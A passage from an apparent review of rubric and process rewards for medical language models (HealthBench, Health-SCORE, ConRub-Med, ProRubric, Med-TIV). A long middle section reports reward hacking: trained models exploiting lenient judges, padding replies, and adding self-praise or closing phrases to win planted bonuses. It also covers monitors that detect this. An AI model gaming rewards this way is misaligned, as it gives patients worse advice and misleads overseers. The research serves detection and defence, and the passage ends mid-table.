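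A reply that tells him to get a test and avoid sex, but doesn't mention his girlfriend, earns 7 + 3 = 10 of 15 possible points, or 0.67. If the same reply also recommends steroids, it loses 8 points and scores 2/15, or 0.13.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines a normalised reward that also gives points for avoiding harm. A reply that doesn't recommend steroids earns those 8 points, and its total is divided by the sum of all the points regardless of sign, here 23. It therefore scores (10 + 8)/23 = 0.78, while the reply that recommends steroids scores 10/23 = 0.43.

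| Reply | Net points | HealthBench formula | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and no sex | 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Test and no sex, plus steroids | 2 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| No sex, plus steroids | −5 | 0 (raised from −0.33) | 0.13 |

An empty reply earns 0.35 under the normalised reward because it contains nothing harmful, but under standard GRPO this does not teach a model to give empty replies. The normalised reward is the net points plus 8, divided by 23, while the HealthBench formula divides the net points by 15. GRPO scores each reply relative to its group, so the added 8 and the divisor cancel out. The two formulas therefore train the model in the same way, as long as no reply has a negative score.

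The difference appears when a score is negative. The HealthBench formula raises negative scores to zero, so the last reply in the table scores the same as the empty one, even though it recommends steroids. Once a reply has reached zero, further harmful advice doesn't lower its score. The normalised reward ranks this reply below the empty one, which seems right for a patient with diabetes. However, the harm term had no effect in the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, because all the criteria in their data had positive weights.

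### How far physicians agree

A rubric makes the standard explicit, but someone still has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that OpenAI collected to check its judge model. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and usually two physicians independently decided whether the reply met it. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

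Physicians agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, though not by a wide margin. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking that share at random would disagree about 35% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 0.709. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

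Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about whether the model should ask for more information (30.0%), followed by criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%). Little of this was due to some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Missing information mattered more, as physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. The latter rate was about the same as in cases with no uncertainty.

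Most of the variation remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that no physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have answered differently on another day.

### Reusable criteria

Rubrics take a lot of work, because physicians have to write the criteria and a judge has to apply them. Language models can save physicians the writing, but their criteria are worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which judges were about 27% more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by models.

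Health-SCORE, developed at the US health company Optum, instead reuses the physicians' criteria. It draws on one HealthBench theme, which covers tasks that use health data such as laboratory results. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, domain experts refined the groups, and the developers wrote one general criterion for each group. For example, "Doesn't invent a laboratory result" and "keeps to the patient's reported symptoms" both became a rule against making up clinical information. The final list has 29 criteria.

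For each new question, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5. Training uses only the relevant criteria, an average of 11.5 per question. A reply gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses a point for each negative one it meets, and the reward is the average of these points.

Health-SCORE depends heavily on selecting the relevant criteria for each question. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 out of 100 on held-out health-data conversations when a model selected the criteria, but only 5.1 when all 29 applied to every question. Training with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question gave 32.1, and a single instruction to be helpful gave 27.8. On its own, the 2.4-point lead over GPT-4.1's criteria could be chance, because the whole theme has only 477 conversations. But Health-SCORE also led with a larger model and on two other test sets, and its results were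 close to those from training on the physicians' original criteria.

The replies also got shorter, averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. In one example, a parent describes a child's ear infection and asks for a structured note. The untrained Qwen3-32B added a bulging eardrum that nobody had reported, and scored −0.25. The trained model kept to the facts and scored 0.82.

GPT-4.1 marked the test replies against the physicians' criteria, which is fairer than using Health-SCORE's own list. In the human check, two experts from the developers' research lab reviewed only 500 of the assignments of original criteria to groups, about a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95%. They checked whether the groups made sense, which is little evidence that the trained model's replies were safe. Some general criteria also look doubtful outside their original cases. One is "The answer should provide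 a combination therapy", which is bad advice whenever a single drug is enough, so safety partly depends on the selection step leaving it out in those cases.

A team at Google Research built RubricsTree, a larger reusable set of criteria for assistants that use personal health data (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real questions and settled on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged as a tree. RubricsTree's scores agreed closely with those of six other experts (a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an earlier automated method). Using it as a training reward improved Qwen models' HealthBench scores by up to two thirds.

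RubricsTree sets the weights automatically by dividing each branch's weight equally among its sub-branches. This avoids arguments about individual weights, but the weights then depend on the shape of the tree. If a tree has two main branches, one with two criteria and the other with ten, each criterion on the smaller branch counts five times as much as one on the larger branch, regardless of clinical importance.

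### Criteria that several models agree on

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to make model-written criteria more reliable. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes faulty ones, groups those with the same meaning and keeps a group only if all three generators contributed to it. Each question has at most ten specific criteria, plus two general ones for factual correctness and appropriateness. The dataset covers 5,166 questions.

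The scoring also differs from HealthBench's. For each criterion, the judge scores the relevant content as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these scores minus a penalty for excessive length. A yes-or-no judge would give the same score to a reply that omits a drug's dose and one that gives a dangerous dose, since neither meets the criterion, but this method scores the omission 0 and the dangerous dose −1.

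When all eight replies to a question earn the same reward, the rewards provide no training signal, so a judge model ranks the replies in pairs. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it prefers the same reply both times, that reply gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1.

The researchers added these components one at a time to the training of Qwen3-4B. The last column is IFEval, a general test of following instructions such as a word limit:

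| Training | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA | PubMedQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 16.6 | 76.4 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one generator | 23.6–26.0 | 14.3–16.4 | 71.6–72.6 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria from all three | 32.7 | 15.1 | 64.8 | 45.3 |
| With −1 for wrong content | 36.4 | 15.8 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| With comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 74.7 |

Requiring agreement and penalising wrong content both clearly helped on HealthBench Hard. But a higher rubric score doesn't imply a better model overall. The final version barely improved on MedXpertQA and did worse than its starting model on PubMedQA and at following instructions.

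The 30-point recovery on IFEval in the last row is hard to explain, because the comparisons changed the training signal for only 90 of the roughly 15,500 groups of replies over three passes through the data. Each version was trained only once, so some of the recovery may be random variation.

Two medical experts rated the criteria for 17 questions without knowing how each criterion had been generated. Both found 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single generator. This supports the method for choosing criteria, but the sample was small, and a set of relevant criteria may still be incomplete. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three generators may make the same error, and that a useful criterion is lost if only one or two of them produce it.

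### Letting the model grade itself

Grading is slow even when the criteria are free. At each training step, Ye, Yue and colleagues sampled four replies to each of 32 questions, with about 11 criteria per question, which required roughly 1,400 judgements. In their first experiments, a separate copy of Qwen3-32B did the grading, which took up 70% to 80% of the training time.

One study trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hard ones, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. With a separate copy of the model as grader during training, its score rose from 14.7 to 44.6. When the model under training instead graded its own replies against the physicians' criteria, the score reached 50.0, training needed half as many processors, and each step took 25% to 35% less time.

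While Qwen3-32B was being trained on its own grades, its grading came to agree slightly more with that of HealthBench's physicians. It was already a lenient grader before training, however, and gave its own replies 28.8 where GPT-4.1 gave them 14.7. Leniency matters less under GRPO if it raises the scores of all replies to a question equally. Overlooking some faults more than others is more harmful, because a model can learn to exploit such errors.

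HealthBench includes an ideal reply for most conversations, but supervised fine-tuning on these replies lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 19.9 to almost zero, as judged by Kimi K2. Ye, Yue and colleagues think this happened because the replies contained no reasoning.

Self-grading removes the need for a separate judge, but physicians still wrote every criterion. When the researchers used synthetic conversations and criteria instead, the model improved less. The training and test conversations also both come from HealthBench, so part of the gain may reflect learning what its physicians tend to ask for. The trained model's replies were more complete but longer and less clear. The main text reports no clinician review of them, so a doctor might not prefer them as strongly as the scores suggest.

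### Choices that remain open

Developers still have to judge how much weight to give harm relative to completeness, because no calculation can establish the right penalty. In the worked rubric, a reply that meets all three positive criteria but recommends steroids earns 15 − 8 = 7 points. A reply that only tells the man to get a test also earns 7. Most doctors would surely prefer the shorter reply, and a penalty of −15 would rank it higher.

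Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Under Health-SCORE's reward, a reply loses as much for unsafe advice as for failing to use the requested headings. ConRub-Med's average gives 1/3 both to a reply with two correct points and one wrong one and to a reply with one correct point and two missing ones. A developer could instead give zero to any reply that triggers a harmful criterion, but judges make mistakes, and a single false alarm would then give a good reply zero.

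Completeness is also hard to define. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases, but physicians who answered 285 of the cases met only about ten criteria on average. A reward for meeting all 30 would push a model towards replies far more exhaustive than a doctor would write. The paper's score therefore uses the physicians' average as a threshold. A reply that meets fewer than ten criteria earns nothing, while ten earn 1/21 of the maximum, 20 earn 11/21 and all 30 earn full marks. This stops a model from collecting credit for a few easy points, but a reply that meets 20 criteria and contains a dangerous error can still score well. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

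The reward also misses harmful advice that no criterion covers. If a reply tells the man to get a test and avoid sex, but also to switch off his insulin pump until the infection clears, it still scores 0.67, because no criterion mentions insulin. Stopping it could kill him. General criteria such as "includes unsafe advice" can catch some of these errors, provided the judge recognises them, but they have a limited effect on the score. With ConRub-Med's twelve criteria, a change from correct to wrong on factual correctness lowers the reward by 2/12, or 0.17, which a model could recover by covering two more of the specific points.

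Perhaps the hardest problem is that clinicians can legitimately score the same answer differently, but a reward must be a single number. A developer could drop the criteria that physicians dispute most, but these include many on emergency referrals, where a mistake is especially dangerous. The developer could instead keep these criteria and weight each one by the share of physicians who endorse it, but most HealthBench cases have only two graders, so that share would usually be 0, 0.5 or 1.

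Adding the missing details to conversations would probably reduce disagreement, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, but the model would then get no practice asking for them. Some disagreement also reflects differences in national practice and guidelines, so a hospital in another country would need its own clinicians to review the criteria before training a model on them.

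## How models exploit rubric rewards

A model trained on a rubric can score higher without giving better advice, which researchers call reward hacking. With a multiple-choice reward, this happens when the model reaches the right letter through flawed reasoning. With a rubric, the judge model may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, which a better judge would fix. The rubric may also omit something important, such as whether a worried parent could find the key advice in a long reply. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because even a judge that applies every criterion correctly would miss what the rubric omits.

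### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge between runs. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. On the untrained model's replies, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 82.9% of criteria and gave false credit on 10.3%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% and gave false credit on 4.8%.

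Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three checkers reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and all three checkers reject the 5-point one. The rate is 5/15, or 33%. If one checker had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is fairly conservative.

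| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the checkers' scores levelled off. The exploitation rate with this judge also rose by about 25 points for the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

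The rate could rise somewhat even without any exploitation. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some unmet criteria at every check, and once the model stops improving, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes would not keep raising the training reward, so they can't explain the whole result.

The strong judge's 15% to 21% may also overstate the problem. On a separate set of replies marked by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the checkers did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). So the judge was probably right in some of the cases where it and the checkers disagreed.

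### Three kinds of judge error

The choice of judge can change a score a great deal, even without any training. Ren and colleagues had two judges score the same HealthBench replies from 500 conversations. The score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini. The standard deviations were only about 0.015, so chance can't explain the gap.

One of these conversations illustrates all three kinds of error that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they classified 53,447 false credits from medical and science training. A user asks whether massive doses of vitamins regrow hair. In each row below, GPT-4.1-mini credited the criterion and GPT-4.1 did not. The percentages are shares of the 53,447 false credits.

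| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Warns that supplements might delay treatment of an underlying problem, and stresses seeing a doctor | Advice to see a doctor, but no warning about delay |
| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | Advises that large doses have not been proven to regrow hair in people without deficiencies | A statement that evidence for massive doses is limited, with no mention of deficiencies |
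| Credit for something similar | 29.4% | Clarifies which vitamins the user means | A list of common vitamins, but no question to the user |

The judges also disagreed on a fourth criterion, which deducts 9 points if the reply doesn't ask the user to clarify the question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that the reply had not asked, but then marked the criterion as not met, so the reply lost no points. The criterion's negative wording seems to have caused the error. Together, the four disagreements account for 26 of the 75 available points, a difference of 0.35 in this reply's score.

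The stricter judge isn't necessarily the better one, since many doctors would accept "limited evidence" as close enough in the second example. But lenient grading errors like these reward particular habits. A model can list vitamins in every reply and earn the points for clarifying the question without asking the patient anything.

In the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Rubric writers could avoid many of the false credits given for partly met criteria by splitting criteria that contain two requirements, though this makes it easier for a model to earn points for one while ignoring the other.

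### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. At each check:

1. The model answers each test prompt ten times with the rubric in its instructions.
2. The same model computes how probable each of these replies is, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without.
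3. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it.

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of reply without the rubric as it would with it.

The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing midway and then levelled off or widened again. In the medical run with the 7-billion-parameter model, this turning point came at step 250, when the checkers' scores also peaked. The weak judge's reward was highest at the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier.

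Stopping training on time would have helped only slightly in this run, because the checkers' average score fell only from 0.379 near its peak to 0.360 at step 450. The gap also can't be used to detect what a rubric omits, because it compares the model's ordinary behaviour with replies written to satisfy that same rubric.

In the same test, the checkers gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The untrained model could evidently write most of the required content, so a large part of what it had to learn was which content a rubric would include.

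### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the one trained by the strong judge on 500 medical prompts. The three frontier models judged each pair of replies twice, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

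| Quality | Untrained | Trained with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's replies had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics encouraged this, because criteria that reward including certain content carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The model met 60.4% of these, up from 25.6%. For criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, the share it met fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

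The evaluators without a rubric are also language models, and no clinician compared these replies. The evaluators' instructions may also have favoured the untrained model, because the scale for factual correctness counts false claims and gives the lowest rating to replies with five or more. A longer reply therefore does worse even if the same share of its claims is false. As replies met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. This suggests that the lower rating is probably due more to longer replies than to less reliable claims, but a patient who reads the whole reply still reads more false claims.

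Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell less after training with the strong judge (0.95 points) than after training with the weak one (2.26 points).

The same pattern appeared more weakly on HealthBench, where criteria that check for errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during training with the strong judge, but its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A higher HealthBench score therefore does not by itself show that the replies are better overall. However, Health-SCORE's training made replies shorter, so longer replies aren't inevitable.

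### Grouping criteria so that extras can't replace the key advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal but attributes it to the way rubric rewards add up points. When points are summed, a reminder to drink water can make up for a missing emergency referral. After training on summed criteria, Qwen3-4B answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria physicians had written for the case. One requires that excess text not distract from the advice to seek care.

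The researchers found this incentive before training the model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's requirements and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20).

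The researchers then scored the trained models in two ways. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on, which include whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
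| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, with critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Summed, plus one criterion on answering the question | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
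| Summed, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric, with the same penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost during training. Shorter replies and heavier weights for critical criteria made almost no difference. In reply to the question about the baby's fever, the ProRubric model wrote half as much and met both criteria.

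The paper offers this as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics were incomplete, but its results support both. Adding one criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points even though the criteria were still summed. Combining this criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points. However, the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so part of its benefit may come from training the model on what the test measures.

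After training with ProRubric, the model still scores well below its starting point on appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so adding material still raises the reward, and replies are three times as long as before training. Deleting the key recommendation lowers ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points.

Grouping can also produce clinically odd results. In the car accident example, a reply that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking fails the emergency group. It loses all 59 points, just like a reply that calls the injuries minor. Grouping also merges many small criteria into a few with several requirements each, and judges often credit these when a reply meets only some of the requirements.

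Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, gave the best result for appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an appropriateness score of 66.3 for a model trained on example replies, each with the highest rubric score of six candidates. Its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, but its MedQA score fell by 5.7 points while ProRubric's stayed level. A developer with good example replies should probably try this before reinforcement learning. The choice of examples seems to matter a lot, since fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's ideal replies lowered its score almost to zero.

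How much ProRubric helps also depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training on summed criteria and 69.8 after, a much smaller drop than in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's reply over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's reply in 80%.

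### Detecting exploitation during training

Developers can also monitor for exploitation during training. Testing how well this works requires knowing when the exploitation began, which is hard to establish in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by planting known biases. One judge scores the reply as usual, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the reply has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The researchers can then see when the model starts to exploit the bonus.

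They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a general set of instructions, with one planted bias per run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, including three of the four on HealthBench:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Kind wishes to the user | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular closing phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
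| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so two of the biases cancelled most of the benefit of training, and the third, self-praise, left the model worse than it was before training. The model began exploiting a feature earlier when that feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the first 60 steps, kind wishes were about as common in good replies as in poor ones, whereas self-praise was less common in good replies. Training for better answers may therefore have held self-praise back at first. A developer who inspected the run at step 300 would probably have missed self-praise, the most damaging of the three biases.

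Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model that reads the training logs but can't see which part of the reward is the bonus. It compares early and late replies, looks for features that have become more common, writes short programs to count them, and narrows down when the change began. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs. For the three HealthBench runs in the table, it estimated that exploitation began at steps 75, 86 and 454.

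Two simpler monitors, which checked a fixed sample of replies one step at a time, missed all three HealthBench runs. A kind wish at the end of a single medical reply looks harmless, so the pattern only shows when one compares replies from different stages. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases, but most dated them less accurately. One put the start of self-praise on HealthBench at step 158, about 300 steps too early.

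The agent doesn't repair anything, so the developer still has to change the judge or the rubric and train again from an earlier point. All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Planted biases are also easier to find than many real ones. A program can count stock phrases, but no such phrase appears in the replies when the judge's flaw is giving full credit for half-met criteria.

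## Rewards for sound reasoning and for gathering information

A multiple-choice reward is an outcome reward, because it scores only the final answer. A process reward also scores the steps that led to that answer, such as a line of reasoning or a question to the patient. It can give less credit to a correct answer that follows bad reasoning, but it needs a judge for the steps, usually another language model.

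### Scoring individual steps

The simplest way to judge reasoning is to label each step plus or minus. In the main test of *MedPRMBench*, the judge model labels a step "+" if it is medically correct and logically sound, and "−" if it contains a clear error. The judge has to return exactly one label per step, so it can't flag a missing step. Reasoning about the man with painful urination could earn a plus for every step even if it left out gonorrhoea.

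To train a model, the developer has to combine these judgements with the mark for the final answer. In *FaithMed* (2026), every step of a reply gets its own advantage:

advantage of a step = advantage from the final answer + λ × advantage from the step's rubric score

The factor λ sets how much the step scores count. Suppose three of eight replies are right, so each right reply gets +1.29 for its answer. One of these three contains a step that misreads the urine culture, and that step scores −1. With λ = 0.5, the step's total is still +0.79, so training makes the misreading more likely. Training would discourage it only if λ were above 1.29.

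*MAPLE* (2026) argues for scoring steps because a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. A reward that averages the step scores would not reflect this, since nine sound steps and one fatal error still average 0.9.

As with rubrics, results depend on the judge. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compares three judge models on questions about medical images. Training worked better with GPT-5-mini as the judge than with MedGemma 27B or Med-PRM, a model built to score medical reasoning. Med-PRM read only the text, so it couldn't check whether a step described the image correctly.

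Models can exploit process rewards too. If a reward checks whether cited evidence supports each claim, a model can retrieve many documents and cite several for every claim, so that one of them probably supports it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) therefore limits how much the model can retrieve.

### Med-TIV, a checker that looks up evidence

A judge may do better if it can consult references. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge, Med-TIV, from Llama 3.1 8B. It reads a question and a worked answer, then alternates between reasoning and searching PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks. Finally, it writes a critique and gives a verdict of 1 (no errors) or 0 (at least one error).

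The checker's own reward is its correctness score multiplied by its format score. Correctness is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 for a properly structured reply, 0.25 if the reply contains too many verdicts, and 0 if it breaks the other rules. The training data had labels for each step and for the whole answer, but the developers used only the whole-answer labels. In each round they trained on 20,000 worked answers, and kept only those on which eight trial verdicts disagreed.

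They then used the checker to choose between answers, not to train another model. A model answered each MedQA question up to 32 times, the checker discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer won. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Majority vote | Majority vote after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
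| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

The checker added about nine points over an ordinary majority vote for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about one for the two stronger models. Some of the nine points may come from the checker's own knowledge, since the model it was trained from, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 70.9% by itself. A checker trained from Qwen2.5-7B, which avoids this problem, still reached 72.4%.

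Looking up evidence contributed little. In a separate comparison, a checker without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 69.6%, and one with search raised it to 70.5%. All these tests measured whether the final multiple-choice answer was correct, so they don't show how well Med-TIV finds flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, which is the main reason to want a process reward.

### Clinical-R1 and rules for good reasoning

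Simple rules can take the judge's place during training. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MedQA with this reward:

reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

- Accuracy is the usual multiple-choice reward of 1 or 0.
- Reasoning is 1 if the reply has separate sections for analysis and conclusion, with both intuitive and analytical thinking in the analysis. It is 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis.
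- Consistency is the share of relevant tokens in the reply, which discourages drifting into other languages.

The right letter is worth 10 of the 12 possible points, but the other terms can still matter a lot because GRPO only compares replies to the same question. If all five replies choose the right letter, four might earn 12 points and the fifth 11.5 because its conclusion doesn't refer back. The fifth then gets an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5.

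None of the reward terms measures whether the reasoning is true. A reply's analysis can refer back to the white blood cells and still misinterpret them.

Gu and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary GRPO, after both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers to about 5,000 questions. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 judged the reasoning by counting the accurate and the unsupported claims in each reply. Each cell gives ordinary GRPO first and Clinical-R1 second:

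| Test | Right answers (%) | Accurate claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 51.1 → 53.1 | 11.1 → 13.0 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| MedMCQA | 48.9 → 58.1 | 7.7 → 9.2 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA | 12.6 → 16.1 | 12.1 → 10.7 | 0.80 → 0.79 |

The judges also counted signs of thorough reasoning. On MedQA, for example, the average number of intermediate goals rose from 3.1 to 5.0. Longer replies tend to score higher on such counts, and ordinary GRPO had shortened the replies more. The untrained model averaged between 0.40 and 0.69 unsupported claims per reply, and both trained models made more. No clinician checked the judges' counts, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is needed.

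### A price on every question

Examination questions supply the facts, but a clinician has to ask for them and decide when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied how the reward affects this behaviour. They trained MedGemma 4B in three simulated settings:

| Setting | Decision | Findings to ask about | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
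| Refill triage | Whether to renew a blood pressure drug or painkiller | 12 | 5 |
| Acute diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Dosing | How strongly to thin the blood, given the risks of clots and bleeding | 6 | 3 |

A program generates each patient, with a hidden level of risk and a yes-or-no value for every finding. At each turn, the model either asks for one finding or commits to an action, which ends the case. It then receives a score:

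score = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

An action worth 0.90 scores 0.81 after three questions. Murphy and Saenz set the values by hand, without validation by clinical experts.

The program also contains the probability of each finding at each level of risk, so it can compute the best possible strategy. At every turn, it works out how each possible answer would change the choice of action, and it stops when no question would improve that choice enough to justify asking it. For one patient with chest pain, the best strategy is to ask about troponin (a marker of heart damage), the ECG, breathlessness and low blood pressure, and then start emergency treatment. The main advantage of using an artificial patient is that this strategy can be computed, which nobody could do for a real one.

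### The patient with abdominal pain

Another test patient has abdominal pain and a hidden emergency. The best strategy is to gather four findings and then start emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The model trained only on the score most often asked for one finding and then admitted the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17. It did this in six of twelve attempts. Admission is an attractive compromise because it works reasonably well for common cases, whereas emergency treatment becomes the better choice only after a model has gathered several findings.

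A model trained with extra reward for informative questions chose emergency treatment after four questions, though not the same four. A third version, trained to ask questions and make decisions in separate updates, did so after eight. Murphy and Saenz picked these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each model behaves this way.

### Credit for questions that reduce uncertainty

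The extra credit uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the patient's level of risk is certain and highest when all levels are equally likely. During training, the model receives

training reward = score + λ × total reduction in entropy

so a repeated question costs 0.03 and earns nothing. The tests used only the plain score.

For acute diagnosis, Murphy and Saenz trained the model three times with each reward. The table shows averages over the three runs, and a case counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's score:

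| Model | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
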